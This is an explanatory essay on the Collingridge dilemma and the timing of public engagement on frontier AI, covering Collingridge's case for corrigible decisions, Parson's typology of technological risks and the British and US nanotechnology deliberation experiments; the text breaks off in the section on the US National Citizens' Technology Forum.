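# Timing public engagement on frontier AI under the Collingridge dilemma

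## What is the Collingridge dilemma, and why does it affect when to consult the public?

The Collingridge dilemma is that people can easily change a technology while it is new but do not yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. David Collingridge, who worked in the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in Britain, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. The dilemma has since become a standard reference in technology assessment, the field that tries to work out the consequences of new technologies for those who must make decisions about them.

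The dilemma affects public consultation because anyone who wants citizens to have a say in a technology must choose when to ask them. That choice is especially difficult for frontier AI, which usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Developers replace these models within months, while effects on work, schooling or politics may take years to show. A government or company that wants to consult the public therefore has to decide when to ask, how often, and about what.

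### The information problem and the power problem

Collingridge started from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people must know that the technology has or will have such effects, and they must be able to change it in a way that avoids them. These conditions tend to hold at different times. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote, and once the need is apparent, change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming". Later writers often call the early difficulty an information problem and the late one a power problem.

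Research cannot fully remove early ignorance about a technology, because some of what one would like to know has not happened yet. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that young technologies keep changing, and that many of their effects appear only after firms have deployed them at scale and people have adjusted their behaviour around them. According to Croy, Collingridge thought that attempts to forecast the consequences of an emerging technology were doomed, and he described choices about such technologies as decisions under ignorance. In such decisions, a person cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone attach a probability to each, as they could when deciding under risk.

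Collingridge used the word entrenchment for the power problem, meaning the process by which investment, habits, dependent systems and interests make a technology hard to change. Part of the difficulty is technical, because other technologies come to depend on it and must be changed too. Part is political, because a successful product gains owners, workers and users who want it to continue. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that the benefits of an innovation are usually concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and shared, so people with a reason to defend the technology organise long before those with a reason to complain.

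Collingridge's own illustration was the motor car in 1908, when it would have been fairly easy to change how people built and used cars. In Hansard (1908), the record of debates in the British Parliament, one member asks whether the government would warn manufacturers that after a certain day it would register no car capable of more than twenty miles an hour. Another, Harold Cox, suggests a ban on vehicles that could exceed fifteen. Cox was concerned about dust and damage to road surfaces. Three years earlier, an officer of the Automobile Club had named dust as the chief cause of feeling against the car, according to *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905) in the trade paper Commercial Motor. Croy lists other effects that nobody could then anticipate: air pollution, lead in petrol, dependence on a non-renewable fuel, and changes in social life. By the time those effects were obvious,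 whole economies depended on cars.

Societies have controlled some technologies, so the dilemma is false if taken literally to mean that they never can. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that industrial countries did clean up cars, though they began only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. The article counts this as a success, provided that the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. Croy similarly argues that there is a middle period between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. People can make reliable predictions to some degree during this period, he argues, and many technologies spend much of their lives in it.

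So the dilemma is better read as a tension whose severity varies from case to case. It depends on whether, and for how long, people know enough to act and can still do so without too much difficulty or expense. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that control has been hardest where the risks depend heavily on how people and institutions respond to an innovation, and where the technology consists of "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities. General-purpose AI fits both descriptions rather well.

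Collingridge was also not very specific about what he meant by "early" and "late", as Liebert and Schmidt (2010) remark in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*. This weakens his argument only a little for the car, but more for AI, because a particular model may be close to retirement while the practice of building businesses and public services on such models is still spreading. A consultation can then be late for the model but early for the practice.

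### Why public engagement inherits the dilemma

Public engagement is any organised way of bringing people without a professional stake into decisions. It differs from polling, which collects the opinions people already hold in answer to questions the pollster has chosen. On an unfamiliar technology, those opinions may be thin. A University of Nottingham blog post on when policymakers should hold public dialogues similarly contrasts dialogue with social or market research, describing dialogue as a democratic experiment that is open to the unexpected.

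The more demanding kinds of engagement involve deliberation, a structured discussion in which participants receive information, hear opposing views and reach considered judgements. A whole population cannot do this at once, so organisers usually convene a mini-public, a small group that deliberates on the population's behalf and is most often chosen by lot to mirror it. A citizens' jury is a small mini-public, and a citizens' assembly is a larger one. *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, from the University of Edinburgh, describes a citizens' assembly as a randomly sampled group that reflects the population's demographic makeup, explores an issue and recommends policy.

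Collingridge himself said little about when or how to consult the public. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, show that he wanted debate about technologies to continue for as long as possible and to include people whom decision-makers normally leave out. But he did not explain how to identify the affected people in advance, bring them into a decision, or ensure that they influenced it. Later writers applied his dilemma to the timing of public engagement, especially those working on "responsible innovation", an approach in which researchers and funders are expected to anticipate the effects of their work and include outsiders in steering it.

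Much of that work favours "upstream" engagement. Pidgeon and Rogers-Hayden (2007), in *Opening up nanotechnology dialogue with the publics*, define this as participation before significant research and development has taken place and before the public has formed firm attitudes. Downstream engagement comes when products are already in use or close to it. Upstream engagement is attractive because few people have yet invested money in any particular design, so accommodating an objection costs little.

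Consulting a citizens' jury instead of a minister does not solve the information problem, because jurors face the same unknown future as the experts, usually with less background. They have no product to try and no neighbour whose job it has changed. *The UK Nanojury as ‘upstream’ public engagement* describes a British jury that considered nanotechnology before most applications were on sale. The jurors also discussed a topic of their own choosing, young people and exclusion. The article concludes that nanotechnology, the organisers' topic, was cut off from the participants' everyday experience. A British jury on the motor car in 1908 would probably have made sensible recommendations about dust, which people could already see, but missed many of the car's later effects.

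Early participants may also have to weigh an innovation's concrete benefits against harms that are still vague. The case for going ahead will then sound better informed than the case against, whether or not it is right. Organisers can correct for this by inviting critics, though the critics will also have to speculate.

Participants in a late consultation can draw on their own experience and on evidence of actual harm, but there may be little left for them to decide. *Moving engagement upstream* (2007) observes that much public engagement begins only after a controversy has broken out, and that it may then serve token purposes, intentionally or not, because commercial or other constraints have already locked in the important decisions. Participants could reasonably conclude that the organisers wanted their approval more than their judgement.

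Collingridge's argument does not carry over perfectly to public engagement, because his information problem concerns consequences. People can have views about a technology without knowing its consequences in detail, such as whether its purpose is good, who should control it, and how much risk is worth taking and for whose benefit. Liebert and Schmidt make a related point that much modern research pursues practical aims from the start, so outsiders can debate those aims before anyone can trace the effects. If they are right, early engagement can be useful, provided that organisers ask about purposes and tolerable risks and do not expect participants to forecast. It is less clear how far people can judge a purpose without knowing what it will lead to, and the case for early engagement depends a good deal on the answer.

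### How the dilemma differs from the pacing problem

Writers on AI often mention the Collingridge dilemma together with the "pacing problem", the claim that law changes more slowly than technology. Larry Downes's popular 2009 version is that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." According to Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, this mismatch leaves some problems under outdated rules and others without meaningful oversight. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that in fast-moving fields such as AI, a rule may rest on assumptions that were true when drafting began but are false by the time it comes into force.

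Thierer's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) argues that the dilemma is "simply a restatement" of the pacing problem that puts more stress on social causes and implies a preference for controlling new technologies pre-emptively. Some recent work similarly merges the two ideas. *The Moral Check* (2026), for instance, cites Collingridge as a source for the pacing problem itself.

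The pacing problem and the information problem are connected but different. If the British Parliament of 1908 had been able to pass any law overnight, it would have had no pacing problem, but it still would not have known to forbid lead in petrol. If everybody understands a hazard but legislation takes ten years, there is a pacing problem and no information problem. Thierer's reading also fits poorly with Collingridge's views as Croy reports them, because if Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, he had no good reason to recommend pre-emptive control based on it.

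Consulting the public faster would be enough if slowness were the only problem, but when nobody yet knows what a technology will do, it only collects the same uninformed judgements sooner. Frontier AI appears to involve both slow consultation and uncertainty about effects. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two problems in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, saying that the pacing problem "compounds" the dilemma, and judge that traditional deliberative processes are poorly equipped for the speed and complexity of AI. An assembly that spends most of a year on a particular model may deliberate before the model's wider effects are known, yet report after the developer has withdrawn it and participants can no longer influence it.

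### Possible responses

Few who invoke the dilemma see it as a reason to give up. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think it insurmountable. He advised favouring decisions that can be reversed quickly and cheaply. Anyone planning public engagement on frontier AI has broadly five options, which can be combined.

One response is to consult the public earlier, before investment and habit have narrowed the choices. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives a reason to hurry, because early design choices have lasting effects as AI systems become part of infrastructure, and the opportunity to set up effective governance may not last indefinitely. The report leaves open whether those who warn of the most extreme risks are right. Early consultation eases the power problem but not the information problem, unless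 participants have something better than guesswork to discuss. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) proposes studying the futures that a technology might bring about, including which regulations people living in those futures would find acceptable.

Organisers could instead consult on questions that stay relevant as models change. A society's view of how much risk it will accept for what benefit probably changes more slowly than the models do. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to judgements of this kind, which do not ordinarily require them to diagnose an urgent technical incident. It also suggests that assemblies could set the limits of emergency action in advance, leaving officials free to move quickly within them. Organisers could also consult on thresholds, which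 are levels of risk, capability or computing power at which a stated duty or restriction begins to apply. A threshold can in principle cover models that do not yet exist, but a rule written for one generation of systems may fit the next one badly.

A third way to address the pacing problem is to consult faster, using online tools and often AI to finish in days or weeks what takes an assembly months. In *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, accepts that deliberation is slow, costly and hard to scale, and that carefully designed AI could help. It also warns that these efficiencies may undermine the purpose of deliberating, which is partly to develop people's civic abilities, because automating too much of the work would take that opportunity away. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains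 of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, objects that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

Consulting the public permanently would remove the need to find the right moment. A standing citizens' body with rotating lay members could consider a technology when it is new and return to it as evidence arrives. The University of Edinburgh page reports a recommendation that the British government set up a permanent, properly resourced citizens' assembly on AI and society. Such a body would suit Collingridge's wish for continuing debate. It would not by itself have any power over entrenched systems, and if its advice were ignored, it would be no better than an assembly that meets once.

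The last of the five options is to slow the technology until consultation can keep up. It is the only one that changes the technology's pace instead of the public's. It is also the most demanding for governments and developers, who would have to accept the delay and trust their rivals to do the same. If testing and limited use reveal a system's effects while its makers can still change it, a slower pace gives the public longer to reach an informed judgement that can make a difference. If those effects appear only under mass use, a delay gives people more time to deliberate but little new information.

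## What did Collingridge himself recommend?

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies they can change cheaply, so they can correct mistakes they fail to foresee. In his view, most attempts to escape the dilemma tackled the information problem. He thought forecasting was hopeless, so he worked on the power problem instead, asking what makes some decisions easier to correct than others.

Collingridge's recommendations are much less well known than the dilemma itself. Genus and Stirling find that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with his arguments in depth. The more detailed accounts discuss corrigibility, his term for how quickly and cheaply people can reverse a mistaken decision. His other remedies, and much of his explanation of why technologies become inflexible, get little attention. Genus and Stirling base this on a reading of one field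 and give no count, so it is hard to say how general the neglect is.

### Deciding under ignorance

The main method Collingridge rejected was Bayesian decision theory. A Bayesian planner lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a probability and a value, and picks the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Nobody can complete that list under ignorance. Collingridge also thought such methods were misleading, because a single figure hides how little the planner knows.

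Collingridge's alternative owed a good deal to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists make progress by exposing errors in their theories, not by proving them true. Collingridge likewise denied that anyone could fully justify a decision. In his view, a sensible decision-maker expects to be wrong, looks for signs of it, and keeps the ability to change course. He followed the political scientist Charles Lindblom in preferring small steps, with the people likely to be affected pressing their own interests at each one.

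According to Croy, Collingridge summed up his advice in three ways that he regarded as equivalent: make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was a mistake, and if the mistake does only minor damage that they can soon repair. A system is easy to control if its operator can respond quickly to an error and the system loses little performance in the meantime. Keeping options open means having several technologies available, so that nobody depends on just one.

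Several costs determine how well an option meets these criteria: the cost of monitoring, the losses a mistake causes while it lasts, and the cost of applying a remedy, which Collingridge called the control cost. If nobody can estimate the control cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, because people who abandon them will have less money tied up in them. He also favoured options that are insensitive to error, meaning that people can find and fix a mistake quickly and that the mistake would "make little difference to the final pay-off".

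Collingridge believed that people could judge all this from the system itself, without knowing how it would affect the world. An engineer can say how long a plant takes to build and how much it costs to close without knowing whether anyone will want to close it. People can also learn from earlier decisions of the same kind. Genus and Stirling suggest that this may be enough to avoid the biggest mistakes, even without operational knowledge of the particular technology.

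However, "easy to correct" covers two abilities. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, argues that a technology is reversible if people can both stop developing and using it and undo its undesirable outcomes. A government that closes its last reactor has stopped using nuclear power but still has the waste, which remains a problem for 5,000 to 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle. Bergen concludes that reversibility is a matter of degree and depends on the technology and its setting.

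### A worked case: electricity supply

Electricity was one of Collingridge's main examples. Suppose, with invented figures, that planners expect to need another 2,000 megawatts of capacity in ten years. They could order one large station, which takes ten years to build and costs £2 billion (£1 million per megawatt), or twenty 100-megawatt units, which each take two years to build and together cost £2.6 billion (£1.3 million per megawatt). If the forecast is right, the large station saves £600 million.

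If demand grows by only 500 megawatts, planners who chose the small units notice the shortfall and stop after five units, having spent £650 million. Planners who chose the large station have probably committed most of their £2 billion before the error becomes clear, and a half-built station produces no electricity. They spend up to £1.35 billion more than they would have spent on the small units.

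Small units are clearly better by Collingridge's criteria. Planners find out sooner if they are wrong, lose less money when they are, and can spend what remains on something else, including energy efficiency. However, they give up economies of scale.

Planners often choose the large station anyway, and Collingridge explained this partly by what he called the hedging circle. Planners worry most about failing to meet demand, so they forecast generously and build to match. Consumers use more electricity because supply is plentiful, and planners take the higher demand as proof that they were right to build. Genus and Stirling describe how this makes expanding the existing system look less risky than investing in decentralised supply or efficiency. The circle also weakens monitoring, because planners would check their decision against demand that the decision itself increased.

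In a 1983 book on nuclear power, Collingridge applied the argument to Britain, France and the United States. He concluded that nuclear power was too inflexible to be worth developing, and that governments should stop work on the breeder reactor, which is designed to produce more fuel than it uses.

### What makes a technology inflexible

Later writers mention entrenchment more than any other cause of a technology's inflexibility. Liebert and Schmidt write that an entrenched technology stays on its path "like a train on a track". Collingridge also named other causes, some of which can make a technology inflexible well before it is widely used.

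Genus and Stirling explain that competition between firms, countries or blocs can reduce technological options as well as increase them. If all the rivals believe that one technology will dominate, they compete to improve it and stop exploring alternatives. They also become less willing to question it, since doubts would put them behind. Leading AI developers appear to be in a similar position.

Scale and lead time are a second cause. Collingridge looked for long construction times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated high-rise blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. These features may make a technology cheaper to run, but they make mistakes slower and more expensive to correct.

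Collingridge also blamed dogmatism, by which he meant the ways a technology's supporters protect it from criticism. He thought experts tended to be too optimistic and too narrowly technical, and to serve the large organisations that commissioned them. He accepted scientists acting as advocates, but complained that some interests could afford many more experts than others, that a few people could dominate a field, and that official secrecy kept important facts from critics.

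Lead in petrol illustrates the problem. Genus and Stirling recount what Collingridge called the "Kehoe" problem, named after the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Other scientists had already warned of the danger. According to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiology professor, told a conference around the time the United States adopted leaded petrol in 1925 that lead was as serious a threat to public health as infectious disease. He predicted that conditions would worsen only gradually.

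Leaded petrol would have been hard to foresee in 1908, but by the mid-1920s, while the industry was still young, at least one prominent expert had foreseen much of the harm. The simple form of the dilemma doesn't account for cases like this, where the warning came early and people went ahead anyway. Collingridge's account of dogmatism at least explains how this can happen.

### Is flexibility worth its price?

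Croy accepts that corrigibility is valuable but argues that Collingridge cannot justify paying for it. Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive. A developer cannot spend everything on finding and correcting errors, and how much it should spend depends on how likely and how serious the errors are. Croy points out that if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either.

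The invented power stations illustrate his point. With only two possible outcomes, the small units are the better choice if the chance of lower demand exceeds about 31 per cent, because £600 million is about 31 per cent of the combined £1.95 billion at stake. Planners who put the chance at 10 per cent should therefore order the large station. But if they refuse to name any probability, as Collingridge would have them do, they cannot tell whether flexibility is worth the extra £600 million.

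Croy also objects to the advice to keep options open. He argues that every decision closes some options and creates others, always leaving a practically infinite number, so only their quality matters. People cannot judge that quality without some ability to predict, and he concludes that in complete ignorance they may as well choose at random.

This criticism is logically correct, but it matters less in practice than Croy suggests. If planners know that one plant takes ten years to build and another takes two, they have some idea how hard each choice would be to reverse, even if they cannot say why they might want to reverse it. They can also check how often earlier forecasts of the same kind were wrong. Croy is correct that Collingridge's approach requires some prediction, but this kind is much easier than predicting what a technology will do to society.

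Flexibility also sometimes requires little sacrifice. A legislature can put an expiry date in a law, and a hospital can try a new system on one ward before buying it for all of them. Croy's argument is strongest when flexibility means giving up large savings or accepting a long delay.

Urgency is the harder problem. Croy says it can be reasonable to proceed less flexibly when time is short, as in the race to the moon, the search for a cure for AIDS and the rush to be first to market. But two of these are races, and Collingridge regarded competition as a cause of inflexibility, not a justification for it. A firm may have a good reason to hurry to market that the public does not share. The search for a cure is different, because delay means more deaths, whoever finds the cure. Genus and Stirling acknowledge a similar difficulty with climate change, which seems to require rapid, large-scale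 change that is hard to reconcile with a preference for small steps.

Liebert and Schmidt go further and suggest that people might stop developing new technologies altogether if they took Collingridge's criteria seriously. That would follow if every technology had to pass a strict test of reversibility, but not from Croy's milder proposal that people always include some corrigible options among those they develop. They would then have something to fall back on without giving up every large or ambitious project. Croy would also let them concentrate on fewer options as their predictions improve.

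### Who does the correcting?

Collingridge's advice assumes that somebody will correct a mistake after discovering it. He proposed that different interest groups learn by trial and error while "sharing power, each having a veto". These vetoes would stop a government or a large company from imposing an inflexible technology on everyone else. They could also protect an established technology, because a group that profited from it could veto the correction.

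Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge was well aware of unequal power but did not explain how people who lack it could influence a decision. They observe that organisers of public engagement often invite people into discussions that have little bearing on the important commitments, which others make elsewhere and sometimes earlier. They therefore want engagement to include groups who press their case uninvited, and to bring out disagreements instead of seeking consensus.

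Genus and Stirling also draw a different idea of accountability from Collingridge. Holding developers responsible for consequences that nobody could foresee is difficult and may be unfair. Genus and Stirling would hold them to account for whether a project is open to criticism, proceeds in small steps, and can be reversed, rather than for its predicted outcomes. The public can use these criteria of Collingridge's while a technology is still being developed, though the proposal leaves open who would enforce them.

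Liebert and Schmidt question whether control has to come from outside. They argue that the dilemma rests on assumptions about time (that a technology moves along a line from science to market), knowledge (that only its later consequences count), and power (that outsiders such as politicians do the controlling). They note that Collingridge himself went on to criticise the dilemma, and they doubt that all three assumptions still hold. For instance, researchers also shape a technology from within. If so, people may be able to change it at several points, and there may be no single moment at which it passes out of control.

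### When knowledge and control conflict in practice

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson tests the dilemma against several decades of experience. He considers separately how much people knew about each risk and how well they could control it. Three kinds of risk have been relatively manageable and three have been difficult, although he does not claim the groups are sharply distinct.

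| Kind of risk | Knowledge | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar way of causing harm | Good | Slow, but usually catches up | Emissions from cars and factories |
| Complex system with a small chance of disaster | Limited | Strong | Civil aviation, nuclear power |
| Research that might itself be catastrophic | Very limited | Strong | Early experiments in genetic engineering |
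| Newly discovered way of causing harm | Poor at first, and disputed | Weak, because the product is already in wide use | Chemicals that deplete the ozone layer |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Poor until many people use the technology | Weak, because users are numerous and scattered | Smartphones |
| Loosely defined group of capabilities | Poor, because the causes of harm vary so much | Weak, because rules easily miss their target | AI, synthetic biology |

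Some new technologies bring familiar risks. A new engine, for example, emits gases whose behaviour chemists already understand, so regulators can know what to measure before harm occurs. In other cases, people have kept control of a technology despite knowing little about its risks. Biologists in the 1970s did not know how dangerous the first experiments in combining DNA from different organisms might be. But the biologists were a small, closely connected group, and they observed a moratorium while they assessed the risks. Parson concedes that this may have been either good management or good luck.

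Parson's most direct challenge to Collingridge concerns nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest example of the dilemma. Operators could not fully calculate the risks, but they built in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules. Parson judges the result a remarkable success. Even the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, with about 35 early deaths and a projected 4,000 from cancer, had a lower toll than coal pollution in the United States in 2010, which caused an estimated 13,200 deaths.

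This shows that an inflexible technology can be fairly safe, but it only partly answers Collingridge. Parson counts deaths, while Collingridge also cared about how much a society loses if it changes its mind. A country could run its reactors for decades without an accident and still find them a very expensive mistake. Parson also excludes nuclear waste and the diversion of material for weapons from his favourable verdict, and the waste is the hardest part to undo.

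Parson recommends acting on the difficult kinds of risk before the evidence is complete, with controls that regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn more. This applies Collingridge's idea of corrigibility to the rules as well as the technology. But Parson would give more of the decisions to technically competent bodies, and accepts that this would move some authority away from democratic institutions. Collingridge distrusted experts working without outside criticism, so he would presumably have wanted the public to keep watch over these bodies.

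### What this implies for public engagement

If Collingridge was right, the value of public engagement depends more on whether the decision can still be corrected than on how early the engagement happens. Consider two citizens' juries on electricity. The first meets a month after the government has signed a binding contract for a large power station, ten years before the station will generate any power. The second meets eight years into a programme of small units, as the utility prepares to order five more. The first jury can change very little, even though it meets early. The second can recommend cancelling the order, and it knows how the existing units have performed.

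Early engagement will still often be more useful, because most technologies become harder to change as they age. But age is only a rough guide, and organisers can look directly at when contracts expire, what else depends on the technology, and who has the authority to stop it. For AI, they would need to look beyond the model. For example, a school that has redesigned its teaching around an AI tutor cannot restore the old arrangements just by cancelling its subscription.

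Collingridge's criteria also give participants questions that do not require forecasting. Jurors can ask how much money a government would lose by cancelling a technology, who is looking for signs of harm, and whether those people are independent of the supplier. They can also consider how much extra they would pay to be able to change course. Croy showed that this amount cannot be calculated without probabilities. When experts cannot provide them, the answer depends largely on how much people mind a large loss, which the public is well placed to judge.

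Participants can influence later decisions too. A jury that meets before anyone understands a technology's effects could recommend a short contract, a date for review, or a list of findings that would reopen the question. Its members may be wrong about the technology, but the next jury could still change the decision.

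## What did the early engagement experiments on nanotechnology do and find?

Between 2004 and 2008, organisers in Britain and the United States asked small groups of people what they thought of nanotechnology while most of its uses were still hypothetical. Nanotechnology is the science and engineering of materials at scales below about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), where their chemical or electrical properties can change. These were among the first deliberate attempts at upstream engagement. They suggest that people can discuss whom a technology should benefit and who should control it before anyone knows its effects in detail. But opinions changed a good deal as participants learned more, and the organisers chose much of the information participants received.

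### The dispute over genetically modified crops

The experiments were largely a reaction to the British dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops. Public confidence in official scientific advice was already low after the BSE ("mad cow disease") crisis when imports of GM soya set off another controversy in 1996. Britain held a national debate, GM Nation?, in 2003. But according to Macnaghten (2009), in *Engaging Nanotechnologies*, industry and governments had made major commitments to the technology by the late 1990s, and attitudes had polarised.

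GM Nation? did not fully meet its objectives. *Moving engagement upstream* attributes this partly to organisational, financial and political constraints, and partly to the firm positions many people already held when they came to the debate's open events.

Holding the GM debate earlier might not have been enough. For *Governing at the Nanoscale*, Kearnes, Macnaghten and Wilsdon (2006) interviewed ten leading figures in the GM dispute and concluded that official assessment had been too narrow as well as too late. The British advisory committee considered the direct risks of each crop separately. Hardly anyone in government considered the wider social and political questions, so people argued about them in a process meant for measuring hazards.

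### The case for moving engagement upstream

In 2004, the think tank Demos published Wilsdon and Willis's pamphlet *See-through Science*, which argued for upstream engagement and was supported by the Environment Agency, England's environmental regulator. As *Democratic technologies* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007) summarises it, the pamphlet argued that dialogue on GM crops began too late to affect the technology's development and overlooked that people were objecting to the assumptions behind the crops as well as the crops themselves. Upstream engagement would therefore let the public help decide which technologies to develop, as well as how to regulate them.

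Wilsdon also listed questions that he thought upstream engagement should raise, including why scientists are developing this technology and not another, who needs it, who will own it and benefit from it, and who will take responsibility if it goes wrong.

The idea gained official support in July 2004, when Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology that the government had commissioned a year earlier. The academies considered nanotechnology upstream because funders had yet to make many of the important decisions, its more radical effects were still hypothetical, and most people had not formed an opinion of it. They recommended a properly funded public dialogue about which directions were desirable and who should benefit from public research money.

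The government agreed to a dialogue, but said it would be crucial in "securing a future for nanotechnologies". The academies instead wanted to ask people whether they wanted the technology, and in what form. A recommendation to stop a line of research would have served the academies' purpose but not the government's.

To study how people received the inquiry, Tee Rogers-Hayden and Nick Pidgeon interviewed 24 people between August 2004 and January 2005 for *Moving engagement upstream*. They spoke to scientists, industry representatives, campaigners, science communicators, academics and a few officials. Some interviewees had expected the academies to bury the issue, but became more hopeful when they learned that the working group included an ethicist, an environmentalist and a consumer representative.

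Most interviewees supported early dialogue but disagreed about its purpose. Some wanted the public to influence research, while others saw an opportunity for scientists to "set the record straight" before alarming stories took hold. One interviewee thought early engagement could manipulate people by letting officials claim that the public had already had its say. Pidgeon had been a member of the working group, so the study was not entirely independent, though it reports a good deal of criticism.

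The inquiry also showed that the choice of method can affect the result. Survey respondents who had heard of nanotechnology and could define it were fairly positive about it. Participants in the inquiry's two workshops, who could question a scientist and discuss possible developments, were enthusiastic about the benefits but worried about long-term risks and control. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon give more weight to the workshops because the participants had deliberated. They also warn that the method matters most when people know little about the subject, as is usual in upstream engagement.

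### NanoJury UK

NanoJury UK met in Calderdale, West Yorkshire, in June and July 2005. Its organisers were the campaign group Greenpeace UK, Cambridge University's Nanoscience Centre, the Guardian newspaper, and PEALS, a Newcastle University research centre with experience of running public engagement. A panel representing several interests monitored the fairness of the process, and a second panel checked the scientific evidence.

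The jury had 16 members, according to Gavelin and colleagues. The organisers recruited some by writing to people on the electoral register and others through youth and community workers. Jasber Singh, a researcher on the jury, puts the number at 25 in *The UK Nanojury as ‘upstream’ public engagement*. The counts may differ because some recruits dropped out.

The jurors spent the first eight evenings (20 hours) on their own topic, youth exclusion. The PEALS team wanted to begin with the participants' own concerns because many people in Britain were tired of consultations that officials then ignored. The jurors then held ten sessions (25 hours) on nanotechnology, the organisers' topic.

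Six witnesses gave evidence on nanotechnology. Each spoke for up to fifteen minutes, then left the room while the jurors worked out questions in small groups with a facilitator's help. The witness then returned to answer them. This arrangement gave people who were new to the subject time to think and made it harder for a confident juror to take over the questioning.

At the end, the jurors wrote recommendations for the development of nanotechnology in Britain and recorded how much support each had. Three jurors attended the presentation to scientists, policymakers and journalists in London that September. Singh recalls that some jurors wanted technological progress to reflect the values of community development. They had talked about crime, drugs and the state of education, and he thought policymakers should have listened to those concerns as evidence about what science should be for.

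Singh also criticises the organisers for choosing the witnesses on nanotechnology in the second half, when the jurors had helped to find those on youth exclusion. He says this left the jurors with "little more than a passive role". This may be difficult to avoid in early engagement, because a resident of Calderdale could suggest a youth worker or a police officer but probably would not know whom to ask about nanoparticles. Organisers could still let jurors call more witnesses after hearing the first few.

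Pidgeon and Rogers-Hayden concluded from the jury that when organisers use an existing method for discussing risk at an earlier stage, they also need to ask different questions, about people's values and the future they want.

### The Lancaster and Demos focus groups

Researchers from Lancaster University and Demos ran five focus groups in London and Manchester in late summer 2005. They wanted to know which issues might become controversial if more people started discussing nanotechnology, so they did not ask for recommendations. They doubted that they could learn this from a survey on such an unfamiliar subject.

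The researchers recruited people who were active in local community or political issues but had no previous involvement with nanotechnology. One group consisted of professional men, another of professional women, and a third of mothers with school-age children. The other two were mixed groups of people interested in politics and in technology. Each group met twice, a week apart, for about two hours each time.

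The first session began with technology in everyday life. The researchers then introduced nanotechnology and handed round a golf ball, a stain-resistant shirt and a tub of anti-wrinkle cream, all made with it. Participants next discussed three accounts of the future: a mainstream one about gradual economic benefits, a utopian one about transforming human abilities, and a sceptical one about risks and social harm. They spent the following week reading, talking to friends and keeping a journal. In the second session, they discussed privacy, human enhancement, interference with nature and how governments should proceed.

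Macnaghten describes how people's views typically changed. At first they knew almost nothing about nanotechnology and were surprised at how much governments and companies were spending on it. They became enthusiastic, especially about medical uses, and then uneasy about unexpected problems. By the end, many doubted that anyone could govern the technology for the common good. One mother who had been keen to try an anti-wrinkle cream said a week later that she would not touch it.

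The utopian account drew the most negative reactions, although it was presumably meant to be attractive. Participants welcomed the idea of treating cancer but disliked a future in which nobody aged and everything was "100 per cent perfect and plastic". Several wanted development to slow down but thought this unrealistic, because companies would take their research abroad and the products would reach Britain anyway.

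In November 2005, twelve of the participants spent a day with twelve nanoscientists at the Natural History Museum in London. Most of the scientists were early in their careers. They shared many of the public's worries and, to the participants' surprise, felt almost as powerless. One said that a doctoral student struggling to make an experiment work has no influence over how anyone will use it. Kearnes and colleagues concluded that future exercises should include research funders, investors and company strategists, since they have more say over what happens next.

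### The Nanodialogues and other British projects

Kearnes also worked on the Nanodialogues, which the government funded through Sciencewise, its programme for public dialogue on science. Participedia's *Nanotechnology Engagement Group* (2019) describes them as four experiments in new methods of upstream deliberation. Gavelin and colleagues studied them in a group of six British projects that also included NanoJury UK and the Lancaster and Demos research.

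The other three projects had different priorities. Small Talk helped science communicators hold 20 events for more than 1,200 people, but most of the early ones were lectures or panel debates followed by questions. Organisers gave out postcards so that people who did not want to speak could record their views. Small Talk reached many times more people than NanoJury UK but gave them far less time to think about the subject. Citizen Science @ Bristol worked with young people, and Democs used a conversation game to help small groups discuss complicated policy issues.

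After studying all six projects, Gavelin and colleagues recommended that governments fund nanotechnology if they give priority to work with a wider social benefit, such as new medicines and sustainable technologies. They also recommended that governments keep looking for risks and base new regulations and labelling laws on what they find. Finally, they called for governments to be more open about who funds and regulates the technology, how they spend public money on it, and what scientists do not yet know.

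### The US National Citizens' Technology Forum

The largest of these deliberative exercises was the National Citizens' Technology Forum, which the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University held with researchers from North Carolina State University in March 2008. The organizers based it on the Danish consensus conference, in which lay people study a subject, question experts and agree on recommendations. They added online meetings so that people across the country could take part.

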